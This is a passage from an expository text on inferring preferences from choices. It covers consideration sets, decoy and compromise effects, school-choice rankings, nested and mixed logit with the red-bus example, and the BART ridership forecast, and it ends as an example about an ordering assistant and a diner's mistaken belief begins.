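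Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. The language model GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one response to another, for 43,834 pairs. The researchers fitted a taste vector with 2,880 features to each simulated person and treated the average of these vectors as the truth. The Bradley–Terry estimate was 63° from the true direction and disagreed with the average utility about which response was better 12% of the time, compared with 41° and 8% for the sign estimate. The method assumes that tastes are symmetric, but nothing in the data forced them to be, so it seems to tolerate some departure from this assumption.

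They also fitted mixtures of two, three and five groups to the same data, using the five answers from each simulated person. The two-group mixture did better than a single Bradley–Terry model and better than the mixtures of three and five groups, but the sign estimator did better than all of them. For an analyst who only needs the average, estimating the groups first may therefore add more error than it removes.

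The 2026 version of *The Sign Estimator* reports that the method also predicts preferences more accurately on real human feedback. This result is useful, but it can't confirm that the method recovers average utility, because the true average is unknown for real people.

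## When menus are hidden, selected or influence the answer

The results so far assume that the analyst knows which options people were choosing from. Most also assume that people's tastes do not affect which menus they see, and that a menu limits what people can take without changing how they compare the options. These assumptions often fail for records from shops, websites and canteens.

### Options that go unnoticed

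A diner may not see every dish on the counter. Marketing researchers use the term "consideration set" for the options a person notices and weighs. If pasta is outside a diner's consideration set, her not taking it is no evidence that she dislikes it. The analyst usually knows what was on the counter but not which dishes she considered.

Gita and Hugo eat at a canteen that serves curry and pasta. Each takes the highest-utility dish they notice, or leaves with nothing if they notice neither. Whether they notice one dish doesn't depend on whether they notice the other.

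| | Gita | Hugo |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of curry | 2 | 1 |
| Utility of pasta | 1 | 2 |
| Chance of noticing curry | 50% | 75% |
| Chance of noticing pasta | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| **Takes curry** | 50% | 50% |
| **Takes pasta** | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| **Takes nothing** | 16.7% | 16.7% |

Gita takes curry whenever she sees it. Hugo prefers pasta, but he overlooks it on two days out of three, and on three-quarters of those days he sees the curry and takes it. An analyst who fitted the logit model to their choices would give both of them a utility for curry that is 0.41 higher than for pasta, which reverses Hugo's preference. Observing more lunches from the same menu would not correct the mistake.

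Varying the menu doesn't help identify the ranking either if attention can change from menu to menu without restriction. Manzini and Mariotti (2012), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, prove that any ranking of the options then fits any choice shares, provided that on every menu people sometimes choose each option and sometimes choose nothing. A ranking fits if the chance of noticing the top dish equals its share, and the chance of noticing each lower dish equals its share among people who did not take a higher-ranked dish. With Gita's shares and pasta ranked first, these chances are 33.3% for pasta and 50/66.7 = 75% for curry, which are Hugo's numbers.

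### Assumptions about attention that help

Manzini and Mariotti recover the ranking by assuming that each dish has its own fixed chance of being noticed, whatever else is on the menu. Taking pasta off the menu then distinguishes the two diners. Gita still takes curry on 50% of days, because she never chose pasta when she had noticed curry. Hugo now takes curry on 75% of days, because he no longer passes it over for pasta. In general, removing a dish raises the shares of the dishes that rank below it and leaves the shares of those above it unchanged.

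The attention rates follow from how often people take nothing. Write N for that share, with the menu in brackets. With three dishes, the chance of overlooking curry is

√( N(curry, pasta) × N(curry, soup) / N(pasta, soup) ).

Each N is the chance of overlooking one dish times the chance of overlooking the other, so the terms for pasta and soup cancel. The method recovers the ranking and the attention rates, but not the size of the utility differences.

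It also requires data on the days when people take nothing. Suppose instead that Gita and Hugo keep looking until they notice a dish. Each then takes curry on 60% of the days when the canteen serves both dishes, and always takes the available dish when it serves only one. There are no other possible menus, so we cannot tell Gita and Hugo apart by their choices.

Even when the model fits, inattention may not be the reason. Manzini and Mariotti point out that the same choices would result if Hugo saw both dishes every day but was only in the mood for pasta on a third of them. The difference would show if he ordered curry and the canteen gave him pasta by mistake. He would be pleased if he had overlooked the pasta, and annoyed if he hadn't been in the mood for it.

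In *Revealed Attention*, Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) make the weaker assumption that removing an option a person hadn't noticed doesn't change what she notices. They apply it to a person who always makes the same choice from the same menu. The assumption holds for someone who reads only the first page of search results, or who considers only the cheapest car, the safest car and the most fuel-efficient one.

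If a diner takes curry, but takes something else when soup is removed from the menu, she must have noticed the soup. Since she took curry anyway, she prefers curry to soup. Only such reversals reveal a preference. If a diner's choices satisfy the weak axiom, the analyst therefore learns nothing about her ranking, because she may have noticed only the dish she took each time.

Masatlioglu and colleagues use a supermarket with two aisles to show how misleading the usual inference can be. Their example can be adapted to a canteen where the front counter holds two dishes and the rest go at the back. Soup and salad always go in front when available. Pasta and salad need large trays that don't fit together, so pasta goes in front only when there is no salad. Curry goes in front only if there is space left. A diner prefers curry to pasta, pasta to soup and soup to salad, but looks only at the front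 counter.

| Available | On the front counter | She takes |
|---|---|---|
| All four dishes | soup, salad | soup |
| Curry, pasta, soup | pasta, soup | pasta |
| Curry, pasta | curry, pasta | curry |
| Pasta, salad | salad | salad |

She never takes pasta when salad is available, but sometimes takes salad when pasta is available. A widely used welfare criterion, due to Bernheim and Rangel, therefore ranks salad above pasta. The reversals correctly rank pasta above salad. Removing salad from the full menu changes her choice from soup to pasta, so she prefers soup to salad. Removing soup as well changes her choice from pasta to curry, so she prefers pasta to soup, and therefore to salad. But no reversal shows where curry ranks, although it is her favourite.

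An analyst can learn something about preferences without assuming how attention works, if she knows the minimum number of options people notice. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2021) assumes such a minimum and lets attention depend on tastes in any way. Suppose every diner notices at least three of four dishes. Each diner then misses at most one dish, so she takes one of her top two. If 30% take salad, at least 30% rank it first or second, but the share who rank it first could be anything from zero to 100%. If the minimum were one dish, the choices would reveal nothing about how diners rank the dishes.

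Barseghyan and colleagues applied the method to households' choices of deductible in car collision insurance. A deductible is the part of a claim that the household pays itself, and a lower deductible means a higher premium. They assumed that each household considered at least three deductibles and that its attitude to risk followed a standard form. Under these assumptions, the choices fit low levels of risk aversion, with at least a quarter of households effectively indifferent to risk. Some earlier estimates of risk aversion had seemed implausibly high.

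For more than three in four households, the model can explain the chosen deductible only if the household was choosing from a limited menu. The choices don't show whether the insurer quoted only some of the options or the household ruled out deductibles it couldn't afford.

People can also overlook part of an option they have noticed. In an experiment reported in *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference*, Conlon (2025) set how much each attribute was worth to participants, so he knew what they should choose. They reacted much more to some attributes than to others. Telling them the value of a desirable attribute greatly increased their attention to it, even when they already knew the value. An analyst who inferred their preferences from these reactions would have been substantially wrong.

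### Menus that depend on expected tastes

Online shops and recommender systems usually show people options they are likely to want. How often people select an option therefore depends partly on its exposure, meaning how often it appears and to whom.

Suppose the canteen's app offers each diner soup and one other dish. The other dish is curry for the 20% of diners the app predicts will love curry, and pasta for everyone else.

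| | Expected curry lovers (20%) | Other diners (80%) | All diners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would take curry over soup | 90% | 25% | 38% |
| Would take pasta over soup | 60% | 50% | 52% |

The app recorded 18 curries and 40 pastas per 100 lunches, which understates the popularity of both dishes. Dividing by the number of offers is worse, because it ranks them in the wrong order. Diners accept 90% of curry offers and 50% of pasta offers, so curry looks more popular, even though more of the population would choose pasta over soup than would choose curry over soup.

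If the app chose at random which dish to offer, curry and pasta would be offered to the same mix of diners on average, and their acceptance rates would approach 38% and 52%. Random menus therefore satisfy the assumption, used in the results on populations' rankings, that the same population faces every menu.

The app can still make some targeted recommendations. Suppose it offers curry to 90% of the expected curry lovers and to a random 10% of the others. Among 1,000 diners, 162 of the 180 expected lovers who get the offer accept it, as do 20 of the 80 others. The raw acceptance rate is 70%. If the analyst divides each acceptance by the probability of the offer, the total is 162/0.9 + 20/0.1 = 380, or 38% of all diners. More than half of that total comes from just 20 people, so the estimate would be imprecise, but it is not biased towards the tastes of the diners the app targets.

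Assigning menus at random doesn't ensure that people consider every option. *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues, 2023) reports an online experiment that varied the menus independently of people's tastes and also varied how hard it was to consider the options. No mix of fixed rankings could explain the choices if people considered every option, but a model in which people with different rankings considered only some options could explain them.

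### Decoys and compromises

Random assignment can also show whether the menu affects how people compare the options on it. In the attraction effect, adding a decoy, an option clearly worse than one already on the menu, makes that existing option more popular.

In an experiment in *Medical rationing choices of laypeople and clinicians are often illogical and inconsistent*, laypeople decided which patient should get a ventilator. Among those who passed an attention check, 37% chose patient B when the only alternative was patient A. When a decoy, patient D, was also a candidate, B's share rose to 49%, although only 1% chose D. When the treatment was the drug remdesivir, B's share rose from 41% to 45%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the two scenarios combined, B's share rose from 39% to 47% (p = 0.004), and clinicians also showed a significant effect.

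Such a rise violates regularity, so a population of people with fixed rankings could not produce it, however much their tastes differed. *A Conditional Probability Hierarchy for Stochastic Choice* (2026) notes that the attraction effect in general violates regularity.

In the compromise effect, an option becomes more popular relative to its original alternative when a new option makes it the middle one. *Deviations of rational choice* describes an experiment by Tversky and Simonson with cameras of low, medium and high price and quality. People who could choose only the low or the medium camera split about evenly. When the high camera was also available, about a quarter chose low, half chose medium and a quarter chose high.

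The medium camera's share did not rise when the high camera was added, so this result satisfies regularity, and a mix of fixed rankings can fit it. But under fixed rankings, the half who chose the medium camera from all three would also choose it over the low camera, and they account for its entire share of the pair. Everyone who chose the high camera must therefore prefer the low camera to the medium one, which would be strange. It is more plausible that the high camera changed how people saw the other two.

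The compromise effect doesn't appear everywhere. The medical experiments found none. *Swipe now, regret later?* reports that the middle option's market share among people paying cash rose from 48% to 64% for a thermos bottle and from 45% to 71% for a box of chocolates. Among people paying by credit card, it fell slightly for both products, by amounts that could be chance.

In *Where are the context effects?*, Cai and Pleskac combined 29,538 observations from 23 papers. Adding an option reliably changed the share of one existing option relative to another, but the attraction and compromise effects only weakly affected an option's absolute share. This is strong evidence against the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and so against the logit model, but much weaker evidence against random utility models in general, which rule out only a rise in an existing option's absolute share when another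 is added.

Decoy effects also depend on how researchers present the options. Devine (2025) cites replication attempts by Frederick and colleagues and by Yang and Lynn, who found decoy effects only in stylised laboratory settings that described the options with numbers rather than pictures. Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, conclude that context effects occur in many domains but can disappear or reverse when conditions change. In their experiment, the strength of the effect depended on the order of the options and on whether people saw numbers or graphics. An analyst therefore can't correct for decoys by subtracting a standard amount.

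### The last apple

Amartya Sen described a dinner guest who is offered a fruit basket. He politely takes nothing if it holds one apple, but takes an apple if it holds two. This violates condition alpha, just as a decoy effect does, because he rejects an apple from the smaller menu that he would choose from the larger one. But he hasn't made a mistake, because he likes apples and doesn't want to take the last one.

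In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to come in for tea. If the acquaintance had offered a choice of tea or cocaine, the guest would have gone home. He would learn something about his host from the larger menu, and so about what staying for tea would be like.

Both choices become consistent if the analyst describes the options more fully. The guest ranks "an apple, with another left for someone else" above "nothing", and "nothing" above "the last apple". But redescribing options in this way can make any choices consistent. If an apple counts as a different option on every menu, no pattern of choices is inconsistent, and choices from one menu imply nothing about choices from another. The analyst therefore needs some reason, apart from the choices themselves, to think that the difference between two menus matters to the person.

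One way to test why a guest leaves the last apple in the basket is for the host to give it to him. If he eats it happily, he was reluctant to take the apple, not to have it. Someone predicting what he will take from the basket has to account for that reluctance, but a host deciding what to put on his plate does not.

Decoy effects look more like errors. It is hard to think of anything people care about that would make B more deserving of a ventilator because D also needs one. *Not Just for Consumers* (Trueblood 2013) reports attraction, similarity and compromise effects in a single perceptual task, where preferences played no part. This suggests that the effects can come from the way people compare things in general, but it doesn't show that they always do. Someone who buys the middle camera, for example, may have inferred from the range on offer what an ordinary buyer needs.

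### Modelling the influence

Another approach is to include the influence in the model. In *Frame-Dependent Random Utility*, Cheung and Masatlioglu (2025) call an option framed if a seller displays it, recommends it or labels it a bestseller. The menu stays fixed and only the framing varies. Each option x has utility u(x) when it is not framed and u(x) + v(x) when it is, where v(x) is never negative. A person chooses the option with the highest total utility.

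One testable consequence of the model is that someone who takes soup while the canteen is recommending pasta will still take soup when the recommendation stops. The only change is that pasta, which she had already rejected, has become less attractive.

The consequences for a population are less obvious. Suppose 70% take soup when the canteen recommends nothing, 45% when it recommends curry, 45% when it recommends pasta and 10% when it recommends both. Soup's share falls with each recommendation, as one would expect. But recommending either curry or pasta alone draws only 25% of diners away from soup. Under the model, anyone who gives up soup when both are recommended switches to one of them, and would also have switched if only that dish had been recommended. Recommending both can therefore draw away at most 50% of diners, leaving soup with at least 20%, so no population that fits the model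 could produce the 10%.

If the choice probabilities follow a version of the logit formula, a diner's choices when up to two options are recommended at a time identify the weights of the framed and unframed options, up to a common unit. Those choices don't show which weights measure what is good for her. She may have learned something true about the pasta from a recommendation, or only noticed the pasta because of it.

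Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, suppose that a person sometimes deliberates and sometimes acts on impulse. With probability α she takes the best option on the menu by her own ranking. Otherwise she follows the logit formula, with a weight w for each option that may reflect how noticeable or familiar it is. The probability that she takes x is

(1 − α) × w(x) / (the sum of w over the menu) + α if x is the best option available.

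Choices from menus of two and three options are enough to identify the ranking, α and the weights. In an example from the paper, α is 0.2 and the ranking is curry, pasta, soup, salad. But curry has a weight of 0.1, while the others have 0.3 each.

| Menu | Curry | Pasta | Soup | Salad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curry, pasta | 40% | 60% | – | – |
| Pasta, soup | – | 60% | 40% | – |
| Curry, pasta, soup | 31.4% | 34.3% | 34.3% | – |
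| All four | 28% | 24% | 24% | 24% |

Changes in the odds show that curry is the best dish and pasta the second best, even though ranking the dishes by frequency would put curry last, since it is the least chosen dish on every menu of two or three that includes it. Adding soup to a menu of curry and pasta raises the odds of curry against pasta from 0.67 to 0.92, because curry keeps the 20% of choices that come from deliberation while the impulsive choices spread over more dishes. Adding curry to a menu of pasta and soup lowers the odds of pasta against soup from 1.5 to 1, because pasta loses the deliberate choices to curry. The model also predicts, correctly in this example, that curry will be the most chosen dish when all four are available.

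This conclusion depends heavily on what the two parts of the formula stand for. Masatlioglu and Vu mention that α could instead be the probability that a person follows a ranking someone has recommended to her. The choices would be identical, but the analyst would recover the recommender's ranking. The basic model also satisfies regularity, so it can't produce an attraction effect without an extension in which some products may be unavailable.

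### How far rankings escape

A ranking task solves Hugo's problem because he has to look at both curry and pasta to rank them, and he will put pasta first. Ranking also removes much of the effect of exposure, provided the researcher gives everyone the same list.

The list itself could still influence the ranking, because it could include a decoy that affects how people order the other options. Robinson and colleagues found only limited influence of this kind in their political surveys. Other researchers can check for it by giving randomly chosen respondents a list with one option removed.

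Another problem is that people may leave out options they like when their rankings have consequences. Many cities ask students to rank schools and then assign places by deferred acceptance. In the standard form, each student applies to the first school on their list. Each school provisionally keeps the students with the highest priority and rejects the rest, who apply to the next school on their lists, until no one is rejected. Students who can list every school gain nothing by misreporting their preferences, so their lists seem to be ideal data.

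Fack, Grenet and He (2019), in *Beyond Truth-Telling*, point out that a student may have no reason to rank schools truthfully even when she can't gain by lying. If she knows her grades are too low for the most selective school, she loses nothing by leaving it off her list, which they call "skipping the impossible". If the form limits how many schools she can list, she may even do better by using the space for another school.

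The study covered 1,590 students who applied to the 11 public high schools in the southern district of Paris in 2013. Students could list up to eight schools, and their priority depended on their grades, with a bonus for those from low-income families. One in five left out the best-performing school. Each school has a cutoff, the lowest priority among the students it admits. For each of the four most selective schools, almost all students above the cutoff listed the school, but the share fell quickly among those below. The pattern remained after allowing for exam scores that don't count towards priority, so weaker students' tastes are unlikely to explain it all. The cutoffs had been similar the year before, so students could guess their chances.

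An analyst who takes the lists as truthful assumes that students like every omitted school less than every school they listed. Fack and colleagues compared this with a weaker assumption, that each student ended up at her favourite among the schools whose cutoffs she met. This replaces the ranking with a choice from a personal menu, which the analyst can work out from the cutoffs. In the table, a school's value is how much further an otherwise average student would travel to attend it rather than the district's lowest-scoring school.

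| | Lists taken as truthful | Admissions taken as choices |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the best-performing school | 5.4 km | 7.3 km |
| Value of a school that 61% omitted | 1.6 km | 4.5 km |
| Assignments predicted correctly | 22% | 38% |
| Average probability given to the actual order of a student's top two | 55% | 62% |

The estimates from admissions predicted the order of students' top two schools better than the estimates from the lists. A statistical test rejected the assumption that the lists were truthful in favour of the weaker one (p < 0.01), but the test depends on the researchers' model of utility being right.

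In simulations, where the true utilities were known, treating students' lists as truthful could reverse the estimated order of schools. One small school had a true value of 1.00 relative to another. Students could list only four of six schools and often left this one out, and its estimated value averaged −2.08 when based on the lists, compared with 1.05 when based on admissions. But using admissions discards most of each list, and the estimates for this school varied about four times as much from sample to sample.

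A compromise is to treat each list as a partial ranking and infer nothing about the schools the student left out. In Paris, this approach alone gave ranges too wide to be useful. Combined with the admissions, it predicted 33% of assignments correctly.

This approach still works only if students rank the schools they list in their true order of preference. Some cities have used a different system, immediate acceptance, in which schools permanently admit students who listed them first before considering anyone else. A student who lists a popular school first and is rejected may find that her second choice is already full, so she may do better by listing a safer school first. Her list then reflects both her preferences and her beliefs about her chances, so an analyst must know or assume something about those beliefs to recover her preferences.

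## Predicting choices from new menus

A city planning a bus route, or a canteen adding a dish, needs to predict what people will choose from a menu that nobody has faced yet. An analyst can get the right choice probabilities from a utility even when it is unclear what that utility means. For example, if the canteen stops serving pasta, Hugo takes curry on 75% of days whether he used to overlook the pasta or was rarely in the mood for it, so a forecaster doesn't need to know which explanation is true.

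But a model that fits past choices can still mispredict choices from new menus. Gita and Hugo chose identically while the canteen served both dishes, and differed only when it dropped one. In *Discrete Choice Modeling*, Betancourt (2026) uses "substitution patterns" to mean how choice probabilities shift when an option is changed, added or removed. He warns that choices from a single menu cannot reveal these patterns, so they have to come from the analyst's model.

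### The red bus and the blue bus

The standard example of a model that gives the wrong pattern involves two buses. In Koppelman and Bhat's version (*Self Instructing Course in Mode Choice Modeling*, 2006), two-thirds of commuters drive to work and one-third take a blue bus. A competitor then starts a red bus with the same vehicles, route, stops and timetable. If nobody cares about colour, drivers should keep driving and bus passengers should split evenly, giving shares of 2/3 for driving and 1/6 for each bus.

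The logit model, by contrast, forecasts that fewer people will drive. Fitted to the original choices, it gives the car an e^u of 2 and the blue bus an e^u of 1. The red bus is just as good as the blue one, so it also gets 1. The sum over the menu rises from 3 to 4, and the forecast shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. In a town of 1,200 commuters, the model predicts that 200 of the 800 drivers would switch to the bus just because it came in a second color. With ten buses that differ only in color, it predicts that only a sixth of commuters would drive.

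The cause is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which keeps the odds of car against blue bus at 2 to 1, so more data on the original menu would not help. The same error occurs when an option is removed. Suppose the analyst fits the model in a town that has both buses, with 800 drivers and 200 passengers on each bus, and the red bus company then closes. The model keeps the odds of car against blue bus at 4 to 1, so it predicts that 160 of the red bus's passengers will drive and only 40 will take the identical blue bus from the same stop.

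Betancourt notes that a second bus might attract drivers if it shortened the wait or freed up seats, but the logit model predicts that some drivers will switch even if it does neither. One remedy he suggests is to leave out options that are not distinct enough from the others. This works when two buses differ only in their paint, but not when the new option is a minibus or a train, which is only partly like a bus.

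### Nested and mixed logit

A nested logit model sorts the options into groups, called nests, and allows the errors within a nest to be correlated. If a commuter is unusually keen on the blue bus one morning, she is probably keen on the red one too. A parameter λ runs from 1, where the errors are independent and the model is the ordinary logit, down towards 0, where both buses have the same error. The nest competes with the car as if it were a single option whose e^u is

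(e^(u₁/λ) + e^(u₂/λ))^λ,

where u₁ and u₂ are the utilities of the two buses. Both are 0 here, so the nest's value is 2^λ and the car's share is 2/(2 + 2^λ).

A mixed logit model keeps independent errors for each person but lets utilities differ between people. Suppose that when the only bus is blue, two-thirds of commuters drive 95% of the time and the other third drive 10% of the time. Overall, two-thirds of trips are by car. After a red bus is added, the first group drives 90% of the time (19/21) and the second group 5% (1/19). The car's total share falls only to 62%, because most of the people a red bus could attract were already taking the blue one.

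| Model | Drive | Take each bus | Red-bus passengers who would drive if it closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 50.0% | 25.0% | 67% |
| Nested logit, λ = 0.5 | 58.6% | 20.7% | 39% |
| Mixed logit, two groups | 62.1% | 19.0% | 24% |
| Nested logit, λ = 0.2 | 63.5% | 18.2% | 17% |
| Nested logit, λ close to 0 | 66.7% | 16.7% | 0% |

All five models fit the original data perfectly, since each predicts that two-thirds of commuters drive when there is only one bus. Their other predictions differ only because of their assumptions about how similar the buses are or how much tastes vary.

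The nested model requires the analyst to decide which options to group into nests, and the independence of irrelevant alternatives still holds within each nest. The mixed model is more flexible. McFadden and Train proved that it can approximate any random utility model as closely as one likes, given suitable variables and a suitable distribution of tastes. The analyst then needs data that can distinguish one distribution of tastes from another.

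### Second choices

A survey asking the red bus's passengers what they would do if it closed could narrow down the possibilities in the table. If nearly all of them name the blue bus, the ordinary logit model is wrong and λ must be small. Everyone's first choices from the menu of three would not show this, because a logit model can match any set of shares on one menu.

Anyone whose favourite disappears from the menu moves to her second choice. The top two places in each person's ranking therefore show where the demand for any single option would go if it were withdrawn, without any assumption about errors. Choice data can show the same thing, but only if the seller withdraws each product in turn. If two products disappear together, some people lose their second choice as well, so the analyst needs third choices or a model.

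Car manufacturers sell many similar models and rarely withdraw one as an experiment. Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes (2004) used a survey carried out for General Motors that asked buyers of new vehicles which other vehicle they would have bought instead. They combined the answers with sales data in a model where tastes for features such as size vary between buyers. If minivan buyers mostly name other minivans, tastes for minivans must vary a lot, whereas an ordinary logit model would be enough if their second choices followed market shares. Berry and colleagues then used the model to predict the effect of General Motors closing its Oldsmobile division. Second choices alone were not enough for this prediction, because some Oldsmobile buyers' second choice was another Oldsmobile.

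Grieco, Murry and Yurukoglu (2024) later used second choices to study the US car market from 1980 to 2018, and found that manufacturers' markups over cost had fallen. Substitution affects markups because a firm whose customers have a close alternative cannot charge much more than its costs. But these second choices are still survey answers from people who had recently bought a vehicle and did not have to buy the other one they named.

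### A forecast for a new railway

The best-known test of a logit forecast concerns the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), an electric railway that opened in the San Francisco area in the early 1970s. Daniel McFadden, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on choice models, set out to predict how many commuters would use it. McFadden (2002) recalls in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* that planners at the time used "gravity models", which estimate travel between two zones from their sizes and the travel time between them. The official forecast, based loosely on such a model, was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips.

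McFadden's team modelled individual commuters instead of zones. They surveyed commuters in 1972 and 1973 and interviewed people again in 1975, when BART was running. According to McFadden, they predicted that BART's share would be 6.3%, and the actual share was 6.2%.

Train (1977), in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models*, fitted a logit model to 771 workers surveyed before BART opened. Of these, 429 drove alone, 178 shared a car and 164 took a bus. The model's variables included cost relative to wages, the time spent riding, walking and waiting, and the number of cars in the household.

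To forecast choices from the new menu, Train added three options: BART reached on foot, by bus and by car. He could calculate their travel times and costs, but earlier choices did not show how commuters would feel about BART's other distinctive features. He assumed that, apart from travel time and cost, commuters would view BART reached by car as they viewed a bus reached by car, and the other two options as they viewed a bus reached on foot.

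With all three BART options on the menu, the model predicted nearly twice as many BART passengers as there were. The whole excess came from the option of walking to the station, since the model predicted too few passengers for the other two. It predicted that 7.5% of commuters would walk to BART, but only 0.6% (four people) did. Train then removed the walking option and the four people who chose it, and recalculated the shares. The new shares match those McFadden reports for every means of transport.

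| | Predicted, all options | Actual | Predicted without walking to BART | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive alone | 53.2% | 59.5% | 55.8% | 59.9% |
| Share a car | 21.0% | 21.6% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Bus | 13.6% | 12.1% | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| BART | 12.3% | 6.8% | 6.3% | 6.2% |

The famous 6.3% therefore seems to be a prediction made after the analyst had seen which option the model got wrong. Even then, some of the agreement was luck, because the observed BART share of 6.2% has a standard error of about one percentage point. That assumes a later sample of about 635 commuters, since the four people made up 0.63% of it. The gap between 12.3% and 6.8% is far too large to be chance.

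The red-bus problem may have contributed to the logit model's overprediction of public transport, since the model had to add three railway options to two similar bus options, but most of the error had other causes. Train checked by fitting two models in which commuters first choose among driving alone, sharing a car and public transport, and then choose among the bus and BART options. Neither assumes the independence of irrelevant alternatives across the whole menu. They overpredicted public transport by 35% and 22%, compared with 37% for the logit model.

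One cause was the assumption that walking to BART was like walking to a bus. A model fitted to choices made after BART opened showed that commuters found the rail option significantly less attractive than its measured times and costs implied. Train tested whether commuters minded a minute of walking, waiting or riding more for BART than for the bus and found no significant difference, so the reason remained unclear.

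Another cause was probably bad data. The walking times to bus stops came from a plan for 1980 that included many extra bus lines. The researchers deleted the lines that didn't yet exist but kept the short walking times based on them. The average walk to a bus in the earlier sample was 1.78 times as long as in the later one, although the bus system had hardly changed. Walking times that were too short would explain why the model still predicted too many bus passengers after people who walked to BART were excluded.

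McFadden admits that the team was partly "right for the wrong reasons". They had overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport, and so underestimated the importance of reaching BART by car or bus. A city that used the model to choose between building car parks and footpaths around the stations could have chosen wrongly, even with an accurate forecast of the total.

Still, ridership on a new railway is hard to forecast. Transfers Magazine's *Scaling the Summit* describes Don Pickrell's 1989 study of ten federally funded US rail projects, in which forecast ridership exceeded actual ridership by 65% on average. The logit model's error with every option on the menu was 82%, larger than that average but smaller than the error in BART's official forecast.

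### Pooling surveys with market data

Asking commuters about a railway before it was built might have shown that they wouldn't walk to it. McFadden thinks researchers have since become much better at forecasting demand for new products by asking people to make carefully designed hypothetical choices. Surveys can also separate influences that go together in real markets. If faster routes always cost more, past trips may not reveal how much people care about speed and how much about price, but a survey can offer a route that is both fast and cheap.

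An analyst who adds survey answers to market data must allow for the two sources having different scales. Suppose a logit model of real trips and a logit model of survey answers give these weights:

| | Real trips | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Each extra pound | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Each extra minute | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Value of a minute saved | 10p | 10p |

Commuters make the same trade-off between time and money on real trips and in surveys, but the survey answers contain twice as much random error. If two routes are otherwise equally good, 73% of real travellers would take the one that costs £1 less, compared with 62% of survey respondents. A model that used the same weights on time and money for both sources would fit neither, and its forecast would depend on how many survey answers the analyst had.

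The solution Betancourt describes for people whose errors differ in size also works for sources of data. The analyst fixes one scale at 1 and estimates the other relative to it. Here, the scale for real trips is 1 and the survey's is 0.5, and both sources then help to estimate a single set of weights. To forecast real trips, the analyst uses their scale. The analyst can pool rankings in the same way, with separate scales for lower places if people order those less consistently.

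Adjusting the scale can't correct every difference between the sources. Suppose the survey weights had been −0.5 for a pound and −0.10 for a minute, so respondents valued a minute at 20p. Doubling them would correct the weight on money but make the weight on time twice as large as it should be. The weights could differ in this way if respondents gave less attention to prices because they weren't spending any money. Swait and Louviere, who drew attention to the scale problem in 1993, proposed fitting a model to each source separately, then fitting a joint model with common weights and a free relative scale. If the joint model fits much worse, the sources differ in more than scale, and the analyst shouldn't pool all the weights.

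Even if the weights agree, people may overstate how often they would use something new. For existing options, the analyst can correct this by adjusting each one's overall popularity to match its real market share. A railway that hasn't opened has no market share, so its overall appeal has to come from the survey or from an assumption like the one that failed for BART. Surveys are therefore hardest to check for new options, which is also where forecasters need them most.

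### Hold-out tests

A hold-out test fits a model to some choices and checks its predictions against others. How much a good result proves depends on which choices the analyst held out. If the analyst fits a logit model to half the commuters in a town with one bus, it will correctly predict that two-thirds of the other half drive, but its predictions will be wrong once the red bus is introduced. The BART study was a harder test because the later commuters had options that the earlier ones did not.

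The experiments with real purchases of sandwiches and olive oil fall between these cases. Both suggest that rankings can predict choices from other menus, but the participants knew their answers could decide what they bought. The results therefore don't show how well hypothetical answers, like those in the retirement survey, predict real behaviour.

*Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (Chen, Fuh and Tsai, 2026) tests a ranking model on 311,089 transactions by 23,721 customers of an online wine shop in Taiwan between 2021 and 2024. The researchers sorted the wines into categories by region, grape and price. None of the customers had ranked anything, so if a customer had bought from one category and never from another, the researchers recorded that she preferred the first. With 100 categories, a customer who had bought from three would supply 291 comparisons.

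Their model is a Bradley–Terry model in which a wine's utility depends on its region, grape and price, and on hidden features that customers value differently. It learns these features from patterns across customers, so what one person buys helps predict what another with similar purchases would like. Because customers see some wines more often than others, the model gives more weight to comparisons it estimates were unlikely to come up.

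Chen and colleagues held out one randomly chosen weekday from each week and predicted which categories customers would buy from for the first time. They compared the model with a list of the most popular categories that the customer had not yet tried. The table shows the average share of a customer's new categories that appeared among the top ten recommendations.

| Method | Share of new categories found |
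|---|---|
| Full model | 9.1% |
| Most popular categories | 7.6% |
| Region, grape and price only | 3.8% |
| Hidden features only | 3.4% |

The full model found about a fifth more of the new purchases than the popularity list, but each half of the model on its own did much worse than the list. With a single recommendation, the full model and the popularity list found almost the same share of new categories (1.25% and 1.24%), although 4.1% of the model's recommendations led to a purchase, compared with 3.0% of the list's. Chen and colleagues did not compare their method with other personalised recommenders, so the test shows the value of personalisation more clearly than the value of treating purchases as rankings.

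The test also provides little evidence about how well the model predicts choices from new menus. The held-out days came from the same weeks as the rest of the data, and the researchers excluded any category that did not appear in both the held-out days and the remaining data. The model can predict demand for a category that the shop has never sold only by extrapolating from the category's region, grape and price, which predicted poorly on their own.

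The model's correction for exposure has a further problem. The records list what customers bought but not what they saw, so Chen and colleagues estimate a category's visibility from how often customers' purchases produce a comparison involving it. A wine that many customers saw and rejected can therefore look like one that few noticed. The hold-out test wouldn't expose this mistake, because the shop promoted mostly the same wines on the held-out days, and a model gains accuracy by learning what the shop promotes as well as what customers like. The shop could separate the effects of promotion and preference by showing some customers a random selection of wines and testing the predictions on what they buy.

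## Using a learned utility to guide action

The wine shop can forecast its sales without separating what customers like from what it promotes, but it has to separate the two to give customers good advice. This is because two utilities can fit past behaviour and predict future behaviour equally well, but lead to different recommendations.

### A diner with a false belief

Jonas is allergic to nuts. The canteen doesn't label its dishes, and he takes the pasta with pesto every day because he believes it is nut-free. It gives him a rash, which he blames on his washing powder. The canteen then installs an ordering assistant that knows every recipe and tries to infer what Jonas wants from his past choices. Each explanation in the table fits all of those choices.

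| What Jonas wants | How he pursues it | What the assistant should order |
|---|---|---|
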